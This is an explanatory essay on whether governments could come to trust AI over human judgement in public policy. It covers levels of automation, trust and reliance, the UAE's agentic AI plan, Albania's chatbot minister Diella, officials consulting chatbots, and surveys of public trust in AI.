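# Whether AI could come to be trusted over human judgement in public policy, and what deferring to it would risk

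## What does it mean for a government to defer to a computed recommendation?

A computed recommendation is the output of a rule, a statistical model or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that suggests an action to an official or ranks her options. Governments use such outputs when they decide whom to investigate, detain or pay. Some officials have also begun to use language models, AI systems that answer questions and draft documents, to help write and assess policy.

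An official defers to a recommendation when she acts on it because of its source, without judging the matter herself. People defer to human experts all the time, often sensibly. For example, a minister may accept an actuary's estimate of next year's pension bill without redoing the calculations. An official who reaches the same conclusion as the computer by reading the file herself has not deferred, although the two cases look the same to an observer. Whether AI could earn the same trust as the actuary in public policy, and what a government would risk by trusting it, depends on what exactly the government delegates.

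### From information to decision

Suppose a benefits agency receives a claim for help with rent from a woman who declares that she lives alone, and it must decide whether to investigate. An investigation takes officers' time, and the claimant may face interviews, demands for bank statements and a stopped payment while they check. The agency can use a computer for this decision in four ways, each of which hands over more of the decision than the one before.

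At the lowest step, the computer informs. The caseworker's screen shows that a second adult has registered a car at the claimant's address, and she decides what to do about it. One step up, the computer recommends. The screen shows the word "investigate", or a score of 82 out of 100, and she may act on it or ignore it. At the next step, the computer sets the default. The investigation opens on Friday unless the caseworker cancels it, and the agency may require her to explain the cancellation in writing. At the top step, the computer decides. It opens the investigation and sends the letter, and no official looks at the claim unless the claimant complains.

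An agency could use the same model, with the same error rate, at every step, but the human's work would change. A caseworker who receives only information has to justify opening an investigation. Once the agency makes investigation the default, she has to justify stopping it, and it goes ahead if she is busy or unsure. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave engineers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They argued that this choice needs care because automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it.

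Practice can drift from the formal arrangement that the steps describe. If caseworkers accept every recommendation without opening the file, the agency has in effect automated the decision, even though a person is still named as making it. At the top step, managers defer in advance, when they approve the system for a whole class of claims they have not seen.

Different kinds of program can occupy any of these positions. A fixed rule that a person wrote and anyone can read might flag every claim from an address with two registered adults. A statistical risk score uses patterns in past claims to estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong, and officials can usually read the score more easily than the reasons behind it. A language model, which engineers train on large amounts of text, could summarise the whole file and draft a memo for or against investigating. It could also draft a paper on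 whether the benefit rules should change. Agentic AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. It might request the vehicle records, compare them with the claim, write to the claimant and book the interview. Recommending is then hard to separate from deciding, because by the time a recommendation reaches the caseworker, the system has already chosen which records to request and which to leave out.

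### Trust, reliance and authority

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) distinguished the ability to make decisions from the power to make them. Many Americans may be able to make presidential decisions, but only one at a time has the power to, which comes from an election. Similarly, a program may be good at picking out mistaken claims but have no power to open an investigation until officials grant it. Some people deny that computers ever decide anything, because humans decide and use computers to do it. Moor replied that this view confuses ability with power, and concluded that to delegate such power "is to delegate control", whatever one thinks about machine minds.

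Why officials confer that power is a separate question from whether they then follow the output, and talk of "trusting AI" tends to blur the two. *Trust in automation*, a widely cited 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning how far her decisions follow the output, whatever she says about it. Other researchers define trust as a willingness to put oneself at risk, which lies somewhere between attitude and behaviour. *Trust Us* compares these two definitions, the most cited in the field, and connects them by having the person weigh her attitude against the risk she perceives. A caseworker could therefore think well of a risk score and still hesitate to follow it when a mistake would leave a family without rent money.

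A computed recommendation has authority when others treat it as settling the matter, so that anyone who departs from it must justify doing so to them. No single caseworker can grant or withdraw that authority, because it depends on what managers, auditors and courts will accept as a reason.

Trust, reliance and authority can each occur without the others. Lee and See describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it, which is trust without reliance. A caseworker with ninety files may rely on a risk score she distrusts because checking its recommendations takes too long. If the agency's manual requires a written reason for every override (a human decision that departs from the recommendation), the score has authority even in an office where the staff distrust it and override it every day. An official who privately puts each hard case to a chatbot may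 both trust it and rely on it, although citing its recommendation would carry no weight at a hearing.

People can also grant authority to a computer that has done very little. Moor imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The managers chose both the size of the cut and the rule for making it. If the announcement works, it is because the audience grants the computer an authority it would not grant the managers.

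Trust still matters. Lee and See hold that it guides people's reliance on a system, especially one too complex for them to understand fully, but does not completely determine it. They want trust to match what the system can do, and their cases include both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Ships and mills differ a good deal from a benefits office. They are easier in one respect, because everybody agrees that a ship should not run aground, but people may disagree about what a benefits office should do.

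### Predictions and values

In a benefits office people may disagree about what counts as a good result, and this matters because a decision combines two kinds of input. It needs predictions of what will happen under each action, and it needs some view of how good or bad those outcomes would be. Decision theorists write the combination as an expected value:

Expected value of an action = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome if one takes the action × worth of the outcome)

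The decision maker calculates this total for every available action and chooses the action with the highest one. A model can supply the probabilities, but someone must decide how much each outcome is worth.

Suppose two officials reviewing the rent claim accept a reliable model's estimate that there is a 20% chance the claim is wrong. Both score leaving the claim alone at zero and finding a wrong claim at 10 points. They differ only on the harm of investigating a claimant who has done nothing wrong. The first official considers this a nuisance and scores it at minus 1. The second has seen tenants fall behind on their rent while officers checked, and scores it at minus 5.

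| | Finding a wrong claim | Investigating a sound claim | Expected value of investigating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | +10 | −1 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2 |
| Second official | +10 | −5 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.0 |

Given the weights each holds, the first official should investigate and the second should not. Both have read the evidence and done the arithmetic correctly. More data could correct either of them about the facts, such as how long payments stop and how many tenants fall into arrears, but data alone cannot settle how much hardship among honest claimants one recovered overpayment is worth. Yet an agency that has its system flag every claim with a score above 15% has adopted the first official's weights, possibly without anyone noticing that it made that choice.

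Better prediction does reduce such disputes. If the model had put the chance at 50%, both officials would have reached a positive total and investigated. If a model could sort the claims into nearly certain errors and nearly certain non-errors, the officials would have little to argue about in most files. This favours accurate systems, but only where the officials already agree on which outcomes matter and roughly which way each one counts.

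### An early argument about governing machines

The earliest public argument about handing government to machines appeared on 28 December 1948, when the newspaper *Le Monde* published a review of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) calls the review the first account of the new science. The reviewer, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle, imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect information on production and markets, forecast the likely course of events and find the most favourable decision, much as a chess program finds a move. In the full text, which the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre reprints in *Règne machinal* (2021), he also doubts that such forecasts would hold, because the rules of human affairs change as people react to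 results, and the Gallup poll had just misjudged President Truman's election. He thought the predictions would be stable only if the public was too unaware to react or was willing to leave matters to a few privileged players. If he was right, a governing machine might predict well partly because people had already agreed to go along with it.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950, but he saw a different danger. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself, and feared the people who would use it to control everyone else. He complained that his contemporaries had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what our purposes should be. He held that a person who passes a choice to a machine remains responsible for it.

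In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. According to the SSRC's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone can program, while choosing comes from judgement and takes in factors outside mathematics, such as emotion. This goes further than the split between predictions and values, since the expected-value formula works only if a person can write her values down as numbers. Weizenbaum conceded that computers might reach correct verdicts in courts and psychiatric clinics. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his work, quotes his objection that they would do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

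Moor thought that this mistook a lack of information for a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat the sick better than anyone in the community she visits, and a computer that has never had an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. Nor did Moor insist that people always be able to override the machine. If computers drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever people took over, more people would die if they were allowed to do so. He drew the limit at basic goals and values "and priorities among them", which computers should never set, because there are no further goals to check the result against. He expected this to rule out very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. The rent claim suggests that it rules out more than he supposed. The two officials both want to recover money and to spare honest claimants, but they disagree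 about the priority between these goals, and that question comes up in every file.

### Single cases and whole policies

Showing that a computer is competent, in Moor's sense, requires testing it, and testing is much easier for some decisions than for others. A case decision concerns one person or event, such as a single claim or a prisoner's release. A policy choice, such as a tax rate, a safety regulation or a budget, sets the terms for everyone.

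Moor distinguished decisions under clear standards, which an observer can mark correct or incorrect, from decisions under fuzzy standards, which often can't be marked that way. In his example of clear standards, betting on horses, a bettor who keeps winning has shown his competence even if he cannot explain his picks. A professor's grades fall under fuzzy standards, so a critic has to examine the professor's reasons for each grade.

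Decisions about benefit claims resemble the horse race fairly closely. An agency handles thousands of similar claims, learns within months whether its investigators found an error, and can compare their findings with the scores. But it learns nothing about the claims it left alone unless it also investigates some at random. And even if a high hit rate shows that the predictions were good, the investigations may not have justified the burden they placed on the people under suspicion.

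A finance ministry that raises a tax has a much harder time judging whether it chose well. It acts once, in one economy, and never observes the same years without the rise. The effects take time to appear and mix with everything else that happens in the meantime. Taxpayers also rearrange their affairs in response, which is Dubarle's problem of rules that shift during the game. Even with full knowledge of the results, people who care more about growth would judge them differently from people who care more about equality. The ministry's disadvantage is a matter of degree, since it can try some regulations in a few districts first and compare its revenue forecasts with what it later collects. But those checks test the predictions within a policy and give little evidence about whether the policy was the right choice.

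When a system's record is thin, a government has to rely more on the reasons for its recommendations, and Moor saw that a computer might supply those too. His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could display the rules that had led to each recommendation. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. A language model also gives fluent reasons on request, for a tax reform as readily as for a prescription. But those reasons don't necessarily describe how it arrived at its answer, so they are weaker evidence of competence than MYCIN's were. Researchers have so far measured computed recommendations mostly on case decisions, where outcomes are easier to score. A system's good record at finding mistaken rent claims gives a government very little reason to defer to it on how generous rent support should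 be.

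## How much deciding have governments already given to AI?

In 2025 and 2026 two governments announced that AI would make official decisions. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to move half of its federal government's work to agentic AI, and Albania named a chatbot as its minister for public procurement. Both announcements described uses at or near the top of the four steps from information to decision, but the documented uses are on lower steps. Ministers and civil servants in other countries have started asking ordinary chatbots policy questions, usually without announcing it.

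| Case | Step announced | What is known to run by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE federal services | Decides | About 140 assistants in one ministry, at an unknown step |
| UAE Cabinet AI Advisor | Recommends | Recommends |
| Albania's Diella | Decides on tenders, later only recommends | Helps citizens online, with no documented role in tenders |
| Chatbots in German and British government | None | Informs and recommends |

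Governments were automating decisions years before officials had chatbots. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, calculated welfare debts and sent out the demands automatically. But such a scheme applies one fixed calculation to one kind of case, whereas a language model can also draft a law or advise a cabinet on whether to pass it.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The state news agency WAM's report, *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mohammed put it more bluntly in a post on X, reproduced in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, writing that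 AI was "no longer a tool" because it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

The same announcement also described AI more mildly, as an "executive partner" that supports decisions, and said the principle that "People come first" would not change. In May the minister who runs the project, Mohammad Al Gergawi, told more than 400 senior officials that AI does not replace people but liberates them. He compared an agent to an extra team member who carries out assigned tasks "exactly the way you want them done", according to WAM (2026). This comes close to a promise that humans will lead, but WAM's account of the speech mentions no decision that a person must make or review.

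The project's name is also ambiguous. Officials call it "agentic AI" in English, but the Arabic term means something closer to "assisting AI", and The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) translates it as "assistive AI". An assistant that prepares a permit application for an official is near the bottom of the steps and an agent that grants the permit is at the top, but a 50% target could count both. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of the company Reem Finance, thought the government could reach 50% if the figure meant services that AI assists, especially simple ones with many users. He expected problems of trust, governance and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

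So far the government has mostly been preparing. In the spring the Cabinet approved a first list of services to convert, in four categories covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public, according to Zawya's *UAE to use Agentic AI in 50% of government operations*. By September, officials had finished a first phase of training staff, listing and assessing the government's services, and setting priorities. The ministries' own projects were to start in the next phase, according to Al Bayan's *المجلس الوزاري للذكاء الاصطناعي والتنمية يستعرض المرحلة الثانية من مشروع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Al Gergawi said in May that his ministry was already running about 140 agentic assistants, but that number does not show what any of them may do without human approval.

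On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports that the government wants to cut the time operations take by at least half and improve the accuracy and quality of its output by 90%. The report gives no current error rate for the second target, so nobody outside the government could check whether it has been met. Mira, an assistant that will let people ask for services in their own words, opens in March 2027 and will deal first with work permits, passports, health care and education. Two days after the Cabinet meeting, 17 companies and institutions joined FedAI. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes the platform as letting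 AI manage government processes "with little human intervention". None of these reports identifies a permit, payment or penalty that an agent now decides by itself.

Because of the plan's incentives, practice could move up the steps even if the formal rules keep people in charge. The prime minister said he would assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the new system. Al Gergawi linked training in agentic AI to promotions and set a goal of having 80,000 federal employees produce as much as 800,000. If a caseworker who now spends thirty minutes on each file had to answer for ten times as many in the same working day, she would have three minutes for each. She could still review them properly if the agents were so reliable that only a few files needed her attention, but the government would first have to show that they were that reliable.

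### AI advice to a whole cabinet

One Emirati system already deals with policy choices as well as individual cases. On 2 September 2026 the government announced the "launch and start of use" of its Cabinet AI Advisor, in the words of Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026). Its 32 specialised AI advisers analyse the policies and laws that come before the Cabinet. They assess each item's financial, economic, social and environmental impact, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. They draw on an approved set of sources, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026).

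Formally this is the second step, because the ministers still decide. But a recommendation for or against a law has to weigh those four kinds of impact against each other. If a factory would create jobs and pollute a bay, the recommendation depends on how much a job counts against clean water. Either someone set that weighting in the system's instructions or the model was left to choose it, and the reports do not specify who set it. The Cabinet will also find this advice much harder to test than a risk score.

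At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a second system, which uses agentic AI to help issue its decisions, to ensure continuity and "swift decision-making". The system may do only the clerical work of writing up what ministers have agreed, or it may put a decision into effect unless a minister objects in time, in which case it determines what happens when no one objects. The agency reported only that the system works "within a governed framework", which would fit either arrangement.

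### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Diella started work in January 2025 as the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reprints the government's claim that Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September of that year and that 36,000 documents carried its digital stamp.

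On 11 September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, an AI system, would become the minister for public procurement, which is the state's buying of goods and services from private firms. He said Diella would independently assess every bid and that Albania would become a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption", as quoted in Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). If officials rig tenders, a government might well want a machine to choose the winner, because a program has no relatives to favour and gains nothing from a bribe.

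The legal arrangement was much more modest than the title. The president's decrees of that month made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that when Rama gave Diella's avatar the floor in parliament, he explained that the decree had made the virtual minister part of his duties.

The government also retreated from the idea that Diella would decide. It has said that Diella will analyse tenders and that human officials will always take the final decision, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*, an Albanian account of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of journalists. This would put Diella on the second step, but even that role seems to lie in the future. In August 2026, almost a year after the appointment, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces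 corruption investigation* (2026) reported Rama as saying that Diella would "eventually" help to evaluate tenders. In an undated government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement at all. In November 2026 Diella's avatar presented a reform of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Më pak burokraci*. Diella's documented work therefore consists of helping people on a website and speaking for the government.

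### The investigation of the agency that built Diella

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella and manages much of the state's digital infrastructure. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors obtained measures against eight people, and the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest (Tirana Times, 2025). The prosecutors suspect the two officials of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated public procurement. No court had convicted any of the suspects when OCCRP published its findings, and the tenders that prosecutors consider suspect do not include Diella's development.

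The allegations raise the question of whether software could have prevented what the prosecutors describe, but they do not show that Diella is corrupt or that its software works badly. In August 2025, men using a car with a police siren seized a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He later said that they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. If his account is true, a program that scored the bids would not have detected the crime, because it did not involve the bid documents. A program might still catch cruder tricks, such as technical requirements that only one company can meet. But the digital expert Erjon Curraj told OCCRP that people have to supply its data, maintain it and check its results. A government that distrusts its officials must therefore still trust the ones who do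 this work.

### What Albania's Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees about Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

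The court rejected the challenge without ruling on whether an AI minister is constitutional. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the grounds. The court can review general rules in the abstract, but these provisions addressed only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures by themselves. A fifth of the members of parliament could not bring a dispute over the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The court also could not examine whether Diella met the conditions for a minister, because the decrees had not appointed it to the Council of Ministers. The court considers Diella a platform without legal personality, used as a tool for processing procurement data.

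The judges went beyond the case to say that the use of AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, responsibilities or accountability, according to the summary in Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). The body or official that holds a power by law remains responsible for anything done through AI. The judges also asked for a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data. According to 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have decided the merits because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They did not accept that calling Diella a minister was only a matter of image.

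The majority's principle resembles Moor's distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide. An official would keep the power to award contracts, however well Diella came to judge bids. This settles who must answer for a bad award, but it does much less to settle how far officials may rely on the system, since an official could still sign every award it proposes without opening the bids. The court did not have to decide whether that would count as human oversight, because no such system was running.

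### Officials who consult chatbots

The less visible uses of AI do not change anyone's legal powers. The most useful account of them is Marsh's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), published by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. It focuses on Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and Marsh presents it as preliminary.

In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on the "active pension", a bill his government had agreed on. He was astonished by what it offered, "even down to specific wording", but did not name the tool or say whether any of its wording reached the bill. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He dictates unsorted ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, thinks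 about the answer and repeats this four or five times. Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements can be true only if thinking about policy is not part of a minister's function, which Marsh finds hard to accept.

Britain's civil service used language models on a larger scale. Redbox, a tool the government built in-house, could summarise documents and present information as a Cabinet note. In the summer of 2025 it had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments. The Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT.

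A summary belongs on the lowest step because it only informs, while suggested ideas or wording for a bill are recommendations. But a summary can matter a good deal when several officials stand between the evidence and the minister. Suppose a junior official asks a chatbot to summarise forty reports on rent support, and the summary leaves out the three that deal with rural areas. Her manager shortens it to two pages, and the minister chooses between the options on the second page. Each has used her own judgement on what she was given, but nobody knows that the rural evidence existed. Marsh cites a warning from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, that nobody may weigh the trade-offs as chatbot answers pass up the hierarchy.

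Human assistants also leave things out, and ministers have always depended on briefings they could not check. A chatbot may well read more of the forty reports than a tired official would. Marsh does not claim that politicians let chatbots think for them, and the few prompts that have become public are fairly harmless. The magazine *New Scientist* obtained seven written by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He asked which podcasts to appear on and what "digital inclusion" means. He also asked one policy question, about why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", and Kyle's seven are a very small sample from which to judge how ministers use these tools.

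### Did a chatbot design the American tariffs?

The most dramatic claim about chatbots and policy is the conjecture that American officials took a tariff formula from one. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on countries with which it considered American trade unfairly imbalanced, including high rates on some very poor countries that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked out a formula that would produce the published rates, then found that several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits. Marsh thinks that officials seem to have taken the formula from a chatbot, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

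The match is evidence that officials took the formula from a chatbot, since an odd formula that turns up in two places may have a common origin. But this formula was very simple, as the chatbots warned, and an official in a hurry could have arrived at it with a spreadsheet. Chatbots also learn from what people have written about trade, so the officials and the software may have drawn on the same ideas independently. The people who tested the chatbots already knew which answer they were looking for, which may have affected how they worded their questions. If officials did take the formula from a chatbot, they ignored the warnings. A dated prompt or an early draft from inside the administration could settle the matter.

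## Do people trust AI more than officials, and why would they?

Surveys seem to conflict on whether people trust AI more than officials, in large part because researchers asked different questions. In a series of international surveys in 2025, more people trusted AI chatbots than trusted their elected representatives. But in surveys in the United States, Britain and Japan, few people wanted AI to make important decisions in place of a human.

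### The 58% figure

The favourable numbers come from Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys that the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project runs with about 1,000 people at a time in some 70 countries. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists rounds in March, May and August 2025. Participants rated how much they trusted or distrusted chatbots, and other people and institutions, to act in their best interest. Only family doctors and public research institutions scored higher than chatbots.

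The most quoted figure is 58%, but reports differ on what it measures. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trust elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same two figures.

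The 58% could be the share of people who trust their chatbot more than elected officials, or the share who trust their chatbot at all. Someone who trusts both her chatbot and her member of parliament counts towards the second share, but she counts towards the first only if she trusts the chatbot more. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust elected officials, at least 30% must trust the chatbot but not the officials. The share who trust the chatbot more could be well above 30%, but it can't be calculated from these two totals.

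The second reading is more likely to be right, because the project's other figures for plain trust in chatbots are close to 58%. Its research director, Agnew, reports 56.6%, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50% across three rounds. *Computer says yes*, an investor's blog post (Gunz, 2026), cites 57% for chatbots and 33% for elected politicians. So about half of participants, or slightly more, trusted chatbots, and about three in ten trusted their representatives. This large gap does not show that 58% of people prefer chatbots to politicians.

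The project also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, and about 37% agreed. *A global snapshot* describes this as the view of "the global public", although most respondents did not agree.

### Less favourable surveys

Four other surveys found much less favourable views of AI. YouGov (2026) questioned 1,099 adult American citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers 5,154 American adults surveyed in July and on 1 August 2026. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm*, analysed answers about the use of AI in parliaments from 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, collected in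 November 2024.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | Do you trust AI chatbots to act in your best interests? | 50% to 58% do |
| Global Dialogues | Could AI make better decisions on your behalf than your government representatives? | About 37% agree |
| YouGov | How much do you trust AI to make ethical decisions? | 23% a great deal or a fair amount |
| YouGov | How much do you trust AI to make unbiased decisions? | 32% a great deal or a fair amount |
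| Eom and colleagues | Can generative AI make the right decisions without human supervision? | 22% agree |
| Rutgers | May AI make the final call, unsupervised, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority? | Under 10% would allow it |
| Pickering and colleagues | Do you support "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions"? | Average of 2.1 out of 5 in the UK, 2.5 in Japan |
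| Pickering and colleagues | Do you support "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians"? | Average of 1.4 out of 5 in the UK, 2.2 in Japan |

Part of the gap may reflect who was surveyed. Global Dialogues covers dozens of countries, and the other four surveys cover three rich ones. According to GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. But nationality cannot explain why the same Global Dialogues participants rated AI highly on one question and poorly on another.

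### A distrusted rival

People could trust AI more than legislators even if most of them trust neither. In written testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reported that only 14% of Americans in his survey trusted Congress to do what is right most of the time. In YouGov's survey, 23% trusted AI to make ethical decisions, while 64% trusted it "not much" or "not at all". The two surveys used different questions, so the difference between 14% and 23% does not measure how much more people trust AI than Congress.

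Some people also preferred AI to politicians before they had used a modern chatbot. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* describes a 2019 poll by Spain's IE University, in which a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven European countries said they would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. The university's Diego Rubio thought this probably reflected growing mistrust of governments.

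AI does much worse when the comparison is about skill. When YouGov asked how capable AI is compared with professionals, only 12% thought it better at writing legislation, while 47% thought it worse. For judging court cases, the figures were 10% and 57%. Global Dialogues instead asked whether a chatbot acts in the user's interest. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* quotes a Bloomberg report in which the philosopher Jeff Sebo points out that chatbots are always available and focus entirely on one user, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. A person can reasonably value that attention and still doubt that a chatbot could draft a good tax law.

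### Advice and decisions

People are more willing to let AI advise than decide. In the Rutgers survey, 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions but not make them, and 26% said the same about parole. For each of the five kinds of decision the survey covered, between 45% and 54% wanted no AI at all.

Global Dialogues participants made a similar distinction. In the August 2025 round, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. Yet the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that about eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings such as handling money, even if asking made the systems slower. Many of the 38% must therefore have wanted a veto over a system they thought could decide better. The two views are consistent if, like Moor, they separate the ability to make a decision from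 the power to make it. But the question about permission concerned personal matters, and participants might have answered differently about a public budget.

Trust also depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of surveys and experiments, describes a 2020 Japanese experiment by Aoki on government chatbots. People trusted a chatbot much less with questions about parenting than with questions about sorting waste. Waste sorting has written rules that a resident can check on the council's website, while a parent who asks what to do about a child who refuses to go to school has nothing similar to check.

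The distinction between advice and decisions resolves only part of the conflict. Almost half of the British respondents in Pickering and colleagues' survey chose "do not support at all" for AI that only helps members of parliament, and nearly four in five chose it for AI that replaces them. British graduates were more favourable than others to AI that assists members, but less favourable to AI that replaces them. Graduates may have seen more clearly what would be lost by delegating, but the survey did not ask for reasons.

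### The tool, the company and the government

Agnew reports that in the project's data, 56.6% of participants trusted AI chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them. For the companies that make the chatbots, the figures were 34.6% and 36.9%. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the questions were worded differently. Participants judged whether chatbots act in their best interests, but for companies they judged whether they "do what is right". A person can believe that a chatbot serves her well and that its maker treats its workers or competitors badly.

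Commercial polling also finds distrust of AI. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories that the polling company Morning Consult tracks, and finds that trust is falling while use rises. In Eom and colleagues' survey, only 29% of Americans agreed that generative AI systems are designed to operate in the public's best interest. That question concerns the systems' designers and everyone else affected, whereas Global Dialogues asked people about their own interests.

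When a government uses AI, people have to decide whether to trust the government as well as the AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, asked people in 33 member countries how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes with AI. Most of the countries were surveyed between September and November 2025, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time*. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average, 43% were confident of better tailored services and 42% of lower costs, but only 35% of fair and unbiased treatment. Another 35% were confident of none of the six outcomes.

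In the same survey, people who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, which counts against the idea that distrust of government drives people towards AI. Pickering and colleagues found this too. In the UK, each extra point of trust in government on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 more support, on a five-point scale, for AI that assists members of parliament. That fell to 0.05 once the researchers took general attitudes to AI into account. Someone who distrusts the government may trust a chatbot because it does not belong to the government, and so has no obvious reason to trust a system the government runs.

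### Experiments on fairness and legitimacy

These surveys leave people to imagine the AI and the decision. In an experiment, researchers describe one decision, vary who makes it, and randomly assign each person a version, so any difference in the ratings comes from the decision maker.

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) told 572 people that either politicians, an AI system or the two together would set the European Union's budget. Participants then rated how far citizens could influence the decision, how good the process was, and how good the result would be. They rated citizens' influence highest when politicians decided alone. They rated the process and result about as highly when politicians and AI decided together as when politicians decided alone. AI alone received the lowest ratings overall. These ratings measure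 perceived legitimacy, and whether people's belief in an arrangement makes it legitimate is a separate question.

*In AI we trust?* (Araujo and colleagues, 2020) reports how 958 Dutch adults rated decisions about individuals made by either AI or a human expert, in short scenarios from the media, health care and justice. They often rated the AI's decisions as highly as the expert's or higher, although they had mixed views about whether automated decisions are fair and useful in general. The participants had nothing at stake, but the result does count against the idea that people always object to a computer making serious decisions.

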